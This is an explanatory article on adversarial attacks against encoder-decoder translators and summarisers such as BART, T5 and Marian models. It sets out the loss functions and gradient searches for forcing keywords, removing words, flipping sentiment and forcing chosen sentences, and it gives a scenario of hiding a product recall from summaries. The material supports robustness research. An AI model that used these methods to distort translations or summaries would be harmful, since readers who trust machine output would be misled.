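# Adversarial attacks that steer sequence-to-sequence text generators through small input edits

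## How encoder-decoder generators work and what an input attack on them is

An encoder-decoder model, or sequence-to-sequence model, is a neural network that takes in one text and produces another, such as a German translation of an English sentence or a two-line summary of a news article. Its encoder turns the input into vectors of numbers, and its decoder uses those vectors to write the output one token at a time. A token is a word, word piece or character that the model treats as one unit. An adversarial attack on such a model makes a small change to the input, often a word or two, that produces a large or harmful change in the output. Researchers run these attacks to measure how robust a model is, but someone could use the same methods to plant a false statement in a translation or keep an awkward fact out of a summary.

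### One sentence through BART

*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presented an encoder-decoder model of the same name, built at Facebook AI. Later attack papers often use it as their victim model, meaning the model under attack. Suppose someone has trained BART to write headlines and gives it the sentence "Policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", an example from *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on attacking such models.

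A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens. BART uses the same byte-pair encoding as the language model GPT-2, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 1,024 numbers in the large version of BART. A typing error can do a lot of damage at this stage. "Protetsers", for example, is not in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser breaks it into fragments, and the encoder receives several loosely related vectors instead of one that represents the word well.

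In each of the encoder's twelve layers, self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted average over all the tokens in the sentence. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of dimension $d$ computed from the two tokens. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the encoder's output as $H = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$, a matrix with one row for each input token. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so replacing the last word of the sentence can change the first word's row.

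The decoder also has twelve layers, and it works from two things: the tokens it has already written, and $H$. It gets at $H$ through cross-attention, which computes a fresh set of weights over the input tokens for each output position. When the headline so far is "Policeman", a good model will put much of that weight on "helps". The last step produces a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

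$$p(y_t = w \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp(z_t^{(w)})}{\sum_v \exp(z_t^{(v)})}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_{<t}$ the output so far and $z_t^{(w)}$ the logit of token $w$ at step $t$. In an invented example, "helps" has a logit of 6 and "arrests" a logit of 2, so "helps" is about 55 times as probable. An edit to the input that lowered the first logit by slightly more than 2 and raised the second by the same amount would reverse their order. The attacker only needs "arrests" to be more probable than every other token, even if its probability is still low.

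Whether an attack works also depends on how the system picks tokens from these scores. Greedy decoding takes the highest logit at every step. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used it for the baseline experiments in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced Google's T5 model. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, extends each of them, and retains those with the best total score. Lewis and colleagues kept five, removed repeated three-word sequences, and tuned the length limits for summaries. An edit that flips the top token under greedy decoding may fail under beam search, because the original wording can remain in another partial output and finish with the best total score. Any description of a victim model should therefore include its decoding settings.

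The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on all the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{M} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

An input edit can therefore affect a late output token in two ways. It changes $H$, which the decoder uses at every step, and it may change an earlier output token, which the decoder then uses as context for all later ones. Once the decoder has written "Policeman arrests", the most likely continuation is a headline about arrests. Training may make this worse, because the decoder always receives the correct preceding tokens during training and never has to continue from a wrong one.

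The effect occurs even without an attacker. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, found that their translator sometimes produced an overconfident full stop or similar mark in the middle of a document. The end-of-output token then dominated every later step, so translation stopped while the speaker was still talking. They fixed this by letting the system rewrite its last two tokens. Their translator has no separate encoder, but it generates text token by token, as encoder-decoder models do.

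### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the other common victims

BART gets its general command of English from pretraining. Lewis and colleagues took 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, damaged each document and trained the model to restore the original. They shuffled the sentences and replaced spans of text, three tokens long on average, with a single mask symbol each, so the model also had to work out how many tokens were missing. The masking covered 30% of the tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as news articles and their published summaries.

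BART's pretraining on damaged text probably gives it little resistance to input attacks. The damage in pretraining is random, while an attacker searches for the most harmful edit available. BART also did not learn to repair text in which one plausible word replaces another.

A fine-tuned model also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. In one sample summary from Lewis and colleagues, BART attributes a study of coral reefs to the journal *Science*, though nothing in the source text supports this. Anyone testing an attack therefore also needs the model's output for the unedited input, to avoid blaming the attack for errors the model would have made anyway.

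T5 differs from BART in ways that affect how an attack is set up. In pretraining it drops 15% of the tokens and generates only the missing spans. It then handles every task as text in, text out, with a prefix that names the task. For example, given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should produce "Das ist gut." The system's operator normally writes the prefix and the attacker supplies only the text after it, so a realistic test leaves the prefix unchanged. Input and output share one vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, which covers English, German, French and Romanian.

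PEGASUS (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) is a summarisation model trained to generate whole sentences that had been removed from documents. The researchers chose sentences for their word overlap with the rest of the text, on the theory that generating them resembles writing a summary. The large version has 568 million parameters and a vocabulary of 96,000 tokens. PEGASUS and BART can split the same misspelling into different tokens, which is one reason to doubt that an edit found on one will transfer to (also work on) the other.

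*Marian* (2018) describes a C++ toolkit for training and running translation models, which the World Intellectual Property Organization used to launch its neural translation service. *PyMarian* (Gowda, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) added a Python interface. A "Marian model" is any translation model trained with the toolkit, so a report of an attack on one should name the language pair and the exact model.

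### Where these models are still in use

Most large language models today are decoder-only, meaning they treat input and output as one continuous sequence and have no separate encoder. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the shift to the release of GPT-3. The failure of encoder-decoders does not seem to have caused it. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining, but after instruction training the encoder-decoders performed about as well and needed less computing power to run.

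Translation, the task encoder-decoders were first used for, has largely moved to language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models were the predominant approach among 36 teams at the 2025 round of WMT, the field's main annual competition. Six teams still reported using an encoder-decoder, some of them alongside a language model. The strongest system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used language models for all 23 translation directions.

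Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues replaced NLLB, the encoder-decoder translator they had used in 2025, with the decoder-only Qwen 3.5. In their preliminary English-to-German tests, the best Qwen variant scored 91.09 on XCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality, against 86.85 for the old system. The old system scored slightly higher on chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation.

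Encoder-decoders are still used where the task is narrow or the model has to be small. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that they can still have an advantage in structured transformations with a clear separation between input and output. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) presents a new family of encoder-decoders adapted from Google's decoder-only Gemma 3 models. In October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared T5Gemma 2 and the older T5 with GPT-5 and other models at turning structured facts into sentences.

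Some dedicated translation systems are also still competitive. A comparison in the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) found that ModernMT, an adaptive neural translator, did better overall than commercial language models, although Gemini Pro beat it on 6 of 14 languages. The comparison also considered privacy, since some clients cannot send their texts to an outside provider. Competition entries are a poor guide to how many older summarisers and translators are still in use, but we guess that the number is not small.

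### What an attacker changes, and to what end

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an altered copy of an input that the model handles as expected, where the copy makes the model fail in a way specified beforehand. Its running example comes from an attack on an English-to-German translator. The model translates "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but when the attacker changes 100 to 102, the German output gives the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. The rest of the translation is unchanged, which shows that a wrong token can disrupt everything after it but doesn't always.

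An attack is untargeted if the attacker only wants to make the output worse or different, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular change, such as the 22°C above. One common targeted attack is keyword insertion, in which a word the attacker chooses must appear somewhere in the output. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect of a single word with the policeman sentence, where replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) in the German translation has the officer arresting the people he was helping. They also study a "non-overlapping" attack, which must change every word of the output. Roth and colleagues classify this as targeted, but we find it more natural to call it a very demanding untargeted attack, because it doesn't require any particular words.

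An attacker can have two main kinds of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker can use the model's weights to compute gradients, which indicate how the output scores would respond to changes in the input. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. White-box access is plausible because the developers of T5 and PEGASUS published their trained models for anyone to download. An operator who has privately fine-tuned one of these models is better protected, but an attacker can still use the public version to search for an edit that may also work on the private one.

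An edit budget limits how much of the input the attacker may change, for example to two words or five characters. How strict that limit is depends on the length of the input. Cheng and colleagues report successful attacks that change fewer than three words. Their translation inputs averaged 11.5 words and their Gigaword news sentences about 30, so a two-word edit replaces roughly a sixth of an average translation input but only a fifteenth of an average news sentence.

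A realistic attack could target an analyst who receives machine-written summaries of several hundred company statements a day and opens few of the originals. One company's press officer guesses which public model the service runs, downloads a copy, and tries small rewordings until the summary no longer mentions a product recall. The press officer doesn't have to break into any system, and the published statement still reports the recall. Translation is similarly vulnerable, perhaps more so, because readers who depend on a translation usually cannot check the source.

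The press officer controls the document but not the task prefix, the decoding settings or the choice of model. The attack is of interest only when the document remains accurate and the summary does not, because writing a misleading press release requires no adversarial search. Deciding when that condition holds is difficult enough to need separate treatment.

In a poisoning attack, unlike an input attack, the attacker tampers with the data before the model is trained on it. For example, in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) planted a hidden trigger by altering 0.2% of the training examples.

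### Why methods for images do not carry over

Much of the early work on adversarial attacks dealt with image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, since no word is one hundredth of the way from "helps" to "arrests". Embeddings are continuous vectors, so an attacker can calculate which direction to move them in, but only a few scattered points in that space correspond to actual tokens.

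Cheng and colleagues tried moving the embeddings freely and then rounding each to the nearest real word. On a sample of 100 Gigaword sentences, this never inserted the desired keyword. The alternative is to search among real tokens, but the number of candidates grows quickly with each additional replacement. With T5's vocabulary, a 30-token input has about 960,000 possible single-token replacements and about 445 billion ways to replace two tokens.

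The other difficulty is the range of possible outputs. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a wrong output is easy to define. A text generator with a 32,000-token vocabulary can produce about 10<sup>90</sup> different 20-token sequences, and many of them are acceptable translations or summaries of the same input. The attacker therefore has to define failure in a form that a computer can score before searching for an input that causes it. The number of possible outputs also makes it hard to force the model to produce one exact sentence.

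Weaker goals are much easier to meet because many outputs satisfy them. Cheng and colleagues left out plain untargeted attacks, reasoning that their method could reach 100% success, possibly by changing only a word such as "the" or "a". Even when the goal is to produce a keyword, the word may appear anywhere in the output.

They concluded from these two difficulties, and from the larger edits their attacks required, that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. We consider this conclusion tentative because they describe an older recurrent design that compresses the whole input into a single vector instead of using cross-attention, and because there is no common scale for comparing changes to words with changes to pixels.

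## Stating the unwanted output as a quantity to optimise

The press officer who wants a recall left out of a summary can see at once whether an edit has worked. A search program also needs to measure how close each failed edit came, because almost every edit it tries will fail. Attackers therefore express the goal as a loss, a number that falls as the output approaches what they want, and their choice of loss determines what a reported success means. Seq2Sick, by Cheng and colleagues, minimises $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ is this loss, $R$ measures how far the input has moved from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

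### How much of the output the attacker dictates

Roth and colleagues point out that attacks on sequence-to-sequence models have no standard set of goals, so two papers that both report "targeted" attacks may have measured different things. Applied to the invented headline "Policeman helps protesters", the main goals look like this:

| Goal | What the output must do | An output that would count |
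|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | Score worse on a quality measure | Policeman protesters help help |
| No word in common | Differ from the original at every position | Officer aids marchers |
| Removal | Leave out "helps" | Policeman joins protesters |
| Keyword insertion | Contain "arrests" | Policeman arrests protesters |
| Changed sentiment or class | Get a different label from a classifier | Policeman bullies protesters |
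| Whole chosen sentence | Match the attacker's text exactly | Army closes parliament |

These goals differ greatly in how much of the output the attacker dictates. Of all 20-token strings over a 32,000-token vocabulary, about 99.94% differ from a given original at every position, and the same share leave out a given token. Only about one string in 1,600 contains a given keyword, and about one in 10<sup>90</sup> is the chosen sentence. These figures don't measure difficulty, since a trained model would never write most of these strings. They don't measure harm either, since "Officer aids marchers" shares no word with the original but is a good paraphrase of it.

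### Making words disappear

An attacker can lower output quality in general by raising the model's log-loss on the correct output, $J(x,y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, did this to translation models that read their input character by character. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Swapping two neighbouring letters in each German word reduced BLEU to 4.94 when they used gradients to pick the worst swap, and to 4.74 when they chose swaps at random. They concluded that a general drop in quality is a poor way to compare attacks on such a brittle system, and recommended more specific goals.

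Measuring a general drop in output quality also treats all errors alike. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Facebook's translator turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. A nonsense translation such as "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong but far less dangerous.

For the goal of no word in common, let $s_t$ be the original output's token at position $t$, and $z_t$ the logits for the edited input. The attacker needs the difference between the original token's logit and the best other logit to be negative at every position. Cheng and colleagues add up these differences but stop each one at a floor of $-\epsilon$:

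$$L_{\text{non-overlap}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

This is a hinge loss, meaning one that stays constant once a condition holds by a set margin. Without the floor, the search could keep lowering the loss at positions where it has already replaced the original word. For example, differences of −10, −10 and +1 add up to −19, which scores better than the −3 from three differences of −1, even though only the first output still contains an original word. With $\epsilon = 1$, the totals become −1 and −3, so the second output scores better, as it should.

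The loss compares the two outputs position by position, so they can still share words. When Cheng and colleagues changed "asia" to "lynn" in a news sentence, the summary went from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". This counts as a success even though "a", "the" and "world" occur in both. A summary that only gained an extra word at the front could usually pass too. In TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, the recipe named after Seq2Sick uses this non-overlap goal, so running it does not test keyword insertion.

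Removing one chosen word also requires a condition at every position, and so again a sum. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, start from a word in the source sentence and collect the tokens of all its dictionary translations in a set $H$. For each token $h$ in $H$, at each decoding step, they add

$$\max\Big\{0,\; z_t^{(h)} - \max_{y \notin H} z_t^{(y)} + \mu\Big\}$$

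This is Seq2Sick's hinge with margin $\mu$, shifted up so that its minimum is zero. The set has to include every translation because otherwise the model could replace one correct word with another and the attack would count as a success. Wu and colleagues consider a hinge better suited to removal than cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. This is probably because an attacker would have to maximise the unwanted word's cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so the search could keep lowering the probability of a word that is already absent.

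### Placing one keyword

A keyword $k$ has to win at only one position, and any position will do. Its gap at position $t$ is the best other logit minus its own, and the attacker needs at least one negative gap. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a minimum in place of the sum:

$$L = \min_{t} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

The loss first appeared a few months earlier in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which used it to make an image captioner mention chosen objects that were not in the picture. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on Seq2Sick.

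Suppose that for the headline "Policeman helps protesters" the keyword "arrests" has gaps of 5.0, 0.8 and 7.0 at the three positions, and that $\epsilon$ is 1. The minimum is 0.8, at the second position, where "helps" is about 2.2 times as probable as "arrests". "Policeman" is about 150 times as probable as "arrests" at the first position, and "protesters" about 1,100 times at the third. Cutting the first gap from 5.0 to 2.0 would not change the loss, but cutting it to 0.5 would switch the search to the first position.

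As the second gap shrinks, "arrests" overtakes "helps" at zero, and the loss keeps falling until the gap reaches −1.0, a total shift of 1.8. Below −1.0 the loss is constant, so only the penalty on the size of the edit still guides the search. A larger $\epsilon$ gives the keyword a safer lead but takes more iterations.

The decoder chooses each word based on its earlier ones, so the gaps shift whenever the output changes. Chen and colleagues therefore computed the gaps along the current caption and updated that caption by rerunning the captioner after every five optimisation steps.

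Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, find the position with the smallest gap in the same way, but then minimise the keyword's cross-entropy there. If "helps" and "arrests" were the only plausible words at the second position, the cross-entropy for a gap of $g$ would be $\log(1 + e^{g})$, which is 1.17 at the starting gap of 0.8, 0.69 at a tie and 0.31 when "arrests" leads by 1.0. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, but this hardly matters in practice because the attack stops as soon as the keyword appears in the translation. Cross-entropy also pushes down every rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability, whereas the hinge involves only the logits of the keyword and its strongest rival.

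Sadrizadeh and colleagues choose the position again at each iteration, and success fell sharply when they fixed it in advance. Their attack beat Seq2Sick overall, but it also measures word similarity differently, so the comparison doesn't show which loss is better.

Chen and colleagues offer a cleaner test, though on images. With one keyword, their logit-based hinge loss succeeded on 97.1% of images and a loss based on log-probability on 99.2%; with three keywords, the rates were 96.0% and 95.7%. They still recommend logits for attacking models trained to give extreme probabilities, because the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. This argument is weaker for cross-entropy than for raw probabilities, because the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the same logit is $1-p$, which stays close to 1 while the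 keyword is unlikely.

### Adding a second keyword

With several keywords, Cheng and colleagues add up the losses, and this leads to what they call keyword collision. Suppose the attacker also wants "guards", which could be a verb in second place or a noun in third:

| Keyword | Gap at "Policeman" | Gap at "helps" | Gap at "protesters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrests | 5.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| guards | 6.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

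Both minima are at "helps", and the loss is 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9. If an edit lifts both keywords above "helps", with "arrests" 0.3 ahead of "guards", their gaps become −0.3 and +0.3 and the loss drops to zero. It can't go lower at that position, because reducing one keyword's gap increases the other's by the same amount, and the headline still contains only one of them. "Policeman arrests guards" could bring the loss down to −2, but the search would have to reduce the gap of 3.0 at the third position, which the minimum leaves out.

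Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask that takes a position out of the running once a keyword from the set $K$ holds it:

$$m_t(x) = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if the top token at } t \text{ is in } K \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{keywords}} = \sum_{k \in K} \min_t \; m_t\Big(\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}\Big)$$

The smallest gap still available to "guards" is now 3.0, in third position. If the other gaps are unchanged, the total should be −0.3 + 3.0 = 2.7. The loss has risen from zero, but the search is now working on the right position.

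Taken literally, however, the formula also bars "arrests" from the position it has just taken. Its smallest remaining gap would be 5.0, the total would be 8.0, and the search would try to insert "arrests" a second time. Cheng and colleagues describe the mask as a way to place the remaining keywords, so the formula is probably missing an exception. Chen and colleagues include that exception in their captioning attack, which closes a position to a keyword only when a *different* keyword holds it. Their version is the better choice for anyone writing the loss from scratch.

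### Keywords taken from the model's own ranking

A word picked at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands may have a large gap at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore tested "nth most likely" targets, for which they ranked the tokens at a position by probability and used the nth as the keyword.

They counted an attack as successful only if the new word replaced a particular old one and the rest of the translation stayed much the same. To check this, they computed the BLEU score between the original and attacked translations, divided it by the score of an ideal output in which only that word had changed, and required the ratio to reach a chosen threshold. In one example with $n = 2$, misspelling "Feministin" as "FbeminisMin" changed "feminist" to "ruin" and left the rest unchanged, for a ratio of 1.00. With $n = 100$, turning "competition" into "throwaway" required changing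 "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", and the ratio was 0.70. The success rate at $n = 100$ was less than a tenth of the rate at $n = 2$.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues found no such collapse. Their success rate on English to French rose from 76.1% at $n = 2$ to 80.8% at $n = 10$ and 85.5% at $n = 100$. On English to German, the rates for the same values of $n$ were 78.6%, 75.3% and 80.8%. Their test was looser because the keyword only had to appear somewhere in the output, at whichever position offered the smallest gap. They also replaced whole tokens, while Ebrahimi and colleagues could only misspell words. However, as the keywords became less likely, the similarity between the edited and original sentences for English to French fell from 0.91 to 0.84, where 1 means the same.

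Such a success rate means little without $n$ and the test used to judge success. Because the keyword comes from the model's own ranking, a high rate also does not show that attackers could insert a word they chose beforehand.

### A whole chosen sentence

To force a complete sentence $S$, the attacker needs a particular token to win at every position. Chen and colleagues go back to a sum, with $S_t$ as the keyword at position $t$ and the earlier words of $S$ as the decoder's context:

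$$L = \sum_t \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq S_t} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

If every gap is negative, greedy decoding must reproduce $S$. The first word matches $S$, so the second step has the right context, and so on to the end.

They obtained the exact target caption 95.8% of the time on 1,000 photographs. Each target was a caption the model had generated for another photograph, so they knew the model could produce it. Cheng and colleagues note that some sentences are impossible for text models to produce. Roth and colleagues list a looser goal, which attackers of dialogue models have also pursued, of finding any input that yields the chosen output, whether or not it resembles a real input.

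### When the goal is the message

A keyword can appear in the output without changing its meaning. In an example from Sadrizadeh and colleagues, the target was the French word "programme", the second most likely token at its position. After they changed "bureaucracy" to "workforce" near the end of an English sentence, the translator wrote "programme de sauvetage" (rescue programme) instead of "plan de sauvetage" (rescue plan), so the attack succeeded. This can easily happen when the target is the second most likely word, which is often a synonym of the first. A keyword can also appear in a sentence that makes no sense. Cheng and colleagues forced "police arrest" into a summary about hunger in North Korea, which then read "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages".

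Two attacks from 2023 target the message of the translation. Both label the finished translation with a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, look for an edit that changes the sentiment of the translation but not of the source. They limit the share of words replaced, allow only synonyms, and reject sentences whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, exceeds 1.5 times the average. To choose which words to replace, they delete each source word in turn and measure how much the translation's sentiment changes.

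Raina and Gales tested Facebook AI's 2019 competition systems on 2,000 news sentences in each direction between English and German and between English and Russian. The attack raised the share of translations with the desired sentiment by more than 30% from German to English and by less than 20% from Russian to English. For comparison, they replaced words with synonyms directly in the English output. With up to 40% of the words changed, attacking the German source shifted the classifier's output more than this direct attack did. They explain that a translation system can introduce strongly positive or negative words, whereas synonyms stay close to the original meaning.

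They then asked volunteers to label 100 attacked translations for each of the two systems that translate into English. The volunteers agreed with the classifier on 89% of the translations from German and 87% of those from Russian, compared with 93% and 92% for ordinary translations. This is reassuring, but the sample seems to have included translations that had the same label before the attack. Agreement could be lower among those whose label the attack changed.

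One of their examples gives some reason for doubt. A German football report said a defender had "unluckily" put the ball into his own net. After the attack, the English version left out "unluckily", and its positive score rose from 8% to 61%, even though the defender still scored an own goal, which few readers would see as good news for him.

The edit also introduced a noticeable grammatical error by replacing "die Entscheidung" with "die Beschluss", where the article has the wrong gender. Volunteers who tried to tell edited sentences from originals did no better than chance, with 49% to 54% correct, but for German and Russian they also had machine translations back into English, which can hide such errors.

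Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, take more care to distinguish a bad translation from a fooled classifier. Their attack, ACT, stops only when the BLEU score between the original and attacked translations is below 40 and the classifier's logit for some wrong class exceeds the correct class's by more than 2. The second condition works like the keyword gap with a margin, but compares classes instead of tokens. A second classifier, not used in the search, then evaluates the result.

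ACT was tested on Marian models and on mBART50, a multilingual translator, using film reviews and news articles with known labels. Against Marian from English to French, the stronger version of ACT changed the class of the translation for 40.2% of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. The best attack designed only to lower translation quality reached 10.2%, and an adapted version of Seq2Sick reached 2.1%. On news articles with four possible topics, ACT's rate was 22.8%, or 11.2% when the attacker required the new topic to be "World".

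When the attack's only stopping condition was a change in the first classifier's label, 28.1% of reviews also changed class according to the second classifier, and the translations stayed fairly close to the originals, with a BLEU score of 58. When the attack had to meet both stopping conditions, success rose to 40.2% and BLEU fell to 30.

A classifier can still misjudge the outcome. In one attack without these safeguards, the translator correctly rendered "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting" in French, but the classifier labelled it positive. In another case, ACT changed "a set of pretrial hearings" to "a games of pretrial hearings" in a report on the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, and the classifier wrongly labelled the French translation as sport. A classifier also has to assign a label to nonsense. When mBART50 translated an edited film review into the French for "There is nothing else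 to do, but there is nothing else to do", the classifier labelled it negative.

Human readers checked 80 of ACT's successes on SST-2, but the result is ambiguous. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report 71.3% agreement between the readers and the dataset's labels. Taken literally, this means that most of the translations kept their original sentiment and that the attack mainly caused the classifier to make mistakes. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude the opposite, so they may have meant agreement with the classifier's new labels. Counting only the successes that the readers confirmed would lower the 40.2% success rate to about 29% if they meant the new labels, or about 12% on the literal reading.

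The edit can also change the class of the input, in which case a changed translation may be correct. An English classifier gave the edited review the same label as the original in only 72% of cases. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the two labels to match, the attack's success rate fell from 40.2% to 33.9%.

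## Finding the edit with the model's gradients

Computing the loss for an edit requires running the model on it, and an attacker cannot try all 960,000 single-token replacements in a 30-token input to T5. With white-box access, the attacker can instead run the model forward once and backward once (backpropagation) to get the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction the input vectors could move. The slope is accurate only for tiny movements, but replacing a word is a large one. Gradient attacks differ mainly in how they deal with this mismatch.

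### Ranking character changes

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their character-level translators with an extended version of HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers from the same group. These translators represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a one in the place for that character and zeros everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated effect on the log-loss $J$ is the difference between two slopes:

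$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the vector for character $j$ of word $i$. If, for example, the slopes at the "l" of "hilft" were 0.2 for "l" itself, 1.5 for "n" and −0.3 for "r", changing "l" to "n" should raise the loss by about 1.3, and changing it to "r" should lower it by about 0.5. The same gradient covers every character at every position, so two runs of the model give nearly 6,000 estimates for a 60-character sentence and an alphabet of 100 characters. Insertions, deletions and swaps can be estimated the same way because each amounts to several flips.

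Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the gradient's estimates by flipping the most promising character in every word of their German test sentences and comparing the predicted rise in loss with the actual one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the predicted and actual rises put the sentences in the same order. The gradient is therefore useful for shortlisting edits but not for predicting the result of one. The test also compared whole sentences, so it is only indirect evidence that the gradient correctly ranks the possible flips within a sentence.

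The simplest way to make several changes is greedy search, which makes the best flip, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to remove words from translations. Replacing one translated word with another is harder, so for that they used beam search, which keeps the five best partly edited sentences at each step. It ranks them by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next flip, which worked better than adding up estimates alone. Both searches could change up to 20% of the characters and rejected any flip that produced another known word, because a translation should change when "nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked).

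The victim model used greedy decoding in these tests. Computing correct gradients through beam search would have required a different decoder design. An attacker whose target uses beam search therefore has to optimise against a slightly different system from the target.

To remove a word from a German-to-English translation, the gradient search needed 1.9 character changes and about 1,900 queries on average, compared with 6.5 changes and 7,800 queries for random edits. The running times were similar, though, because the gradient search also spends time on backward passes and sorting. Gradients help more when there are more edits to choose from. When the goal was only to lower BLEU, they gave no advantage for swaps, since a letter has few neighbours to swap with. They did help with flips, which can replace a letter with any other in the alphabet. Flips chosen with gradients reduced the German-to-English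 score to 4.50, while random flips reduced it only to 6.87.

In one attack, misspelling "Auguste" as "Afuiguste" changed the name "Augustine" in the translation to "Rutgers" without changing the rest. In another, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" (psychotherapist) as "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the model translate it as "psychopath". Later attacks replace whole words or word pieces, mainly because a human reader would immediately notice misspellings like these.

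### Why rounding at the end fails

Cheng and colleagues tried moving word embeddings freely and rounding them to real words at the end, but this failed on all 100 Gigaword sentences they tested. It failed even though an attacker can move embeddings by any amount, which seems to make them better suited to gradient methods than one-hot characters.

The search lowers the loss at the exact point it reaches, but the nearest word can be far from that point, so rounding to that word can turn a low loss into a high one. Cheng and colleagues attribute this distance to the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of points in a space with many dimensions to lie far apart. For example, an error of 0.1 in each of 300 coordinates adds up to a distance of about 1.7.

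Rounding probably also cancelled some edits. An unconstrained search can stop after a small movement if that is enough to reach the goal, and the nearest word to the new position may still be the original one.

### Seq2Sick's projected search

Seq2Sick deals with this by returning to real words in every iteration, so that each new gradient describes an actual sentence. If $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $\delta_i$ the change to it and $\mathbb{W}$ the set of all word embeddings, the full problem is

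$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in \mathbb{W}} \lVert x_i + \delta_i - w \rVert_2 \quad \text{with every } x_i + \delta_i \in \mathbb{W}$$

$L$ is the keyword or non-overlap loss. The second term, a group lasso, limits how many words change. The third term penalises distance from the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues added it because the search tended to drift into regions with few or no words.

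An iteration has three steps. The first moves every word's vector down the slope of the loss, with step size $\eta$:

$$u_i = \delta_i - \eta \nabla_{\delta_i} L$$

The second shortens each change by a fixed amount, $\eta\lambda_1$, and sets any change shorter than that to zero:

$$u_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\eta\lambda_1}{\lVert u_i \rVert_2}\Big)\, u_i$$

The third step is the projection, which replaces $x_i + u_i$ with the nearest embedding in $\mathbb{W}$. This is the slowest step because it compares every position with the whole vocabulary. The paper's listing has a plus sign in the gradient step, which is probably a misprint, since it would raise the loss that the method is meant to minimise. The listing also shortens the changes before the gradient step, whereas a group lasso usually shortens them afterwards.

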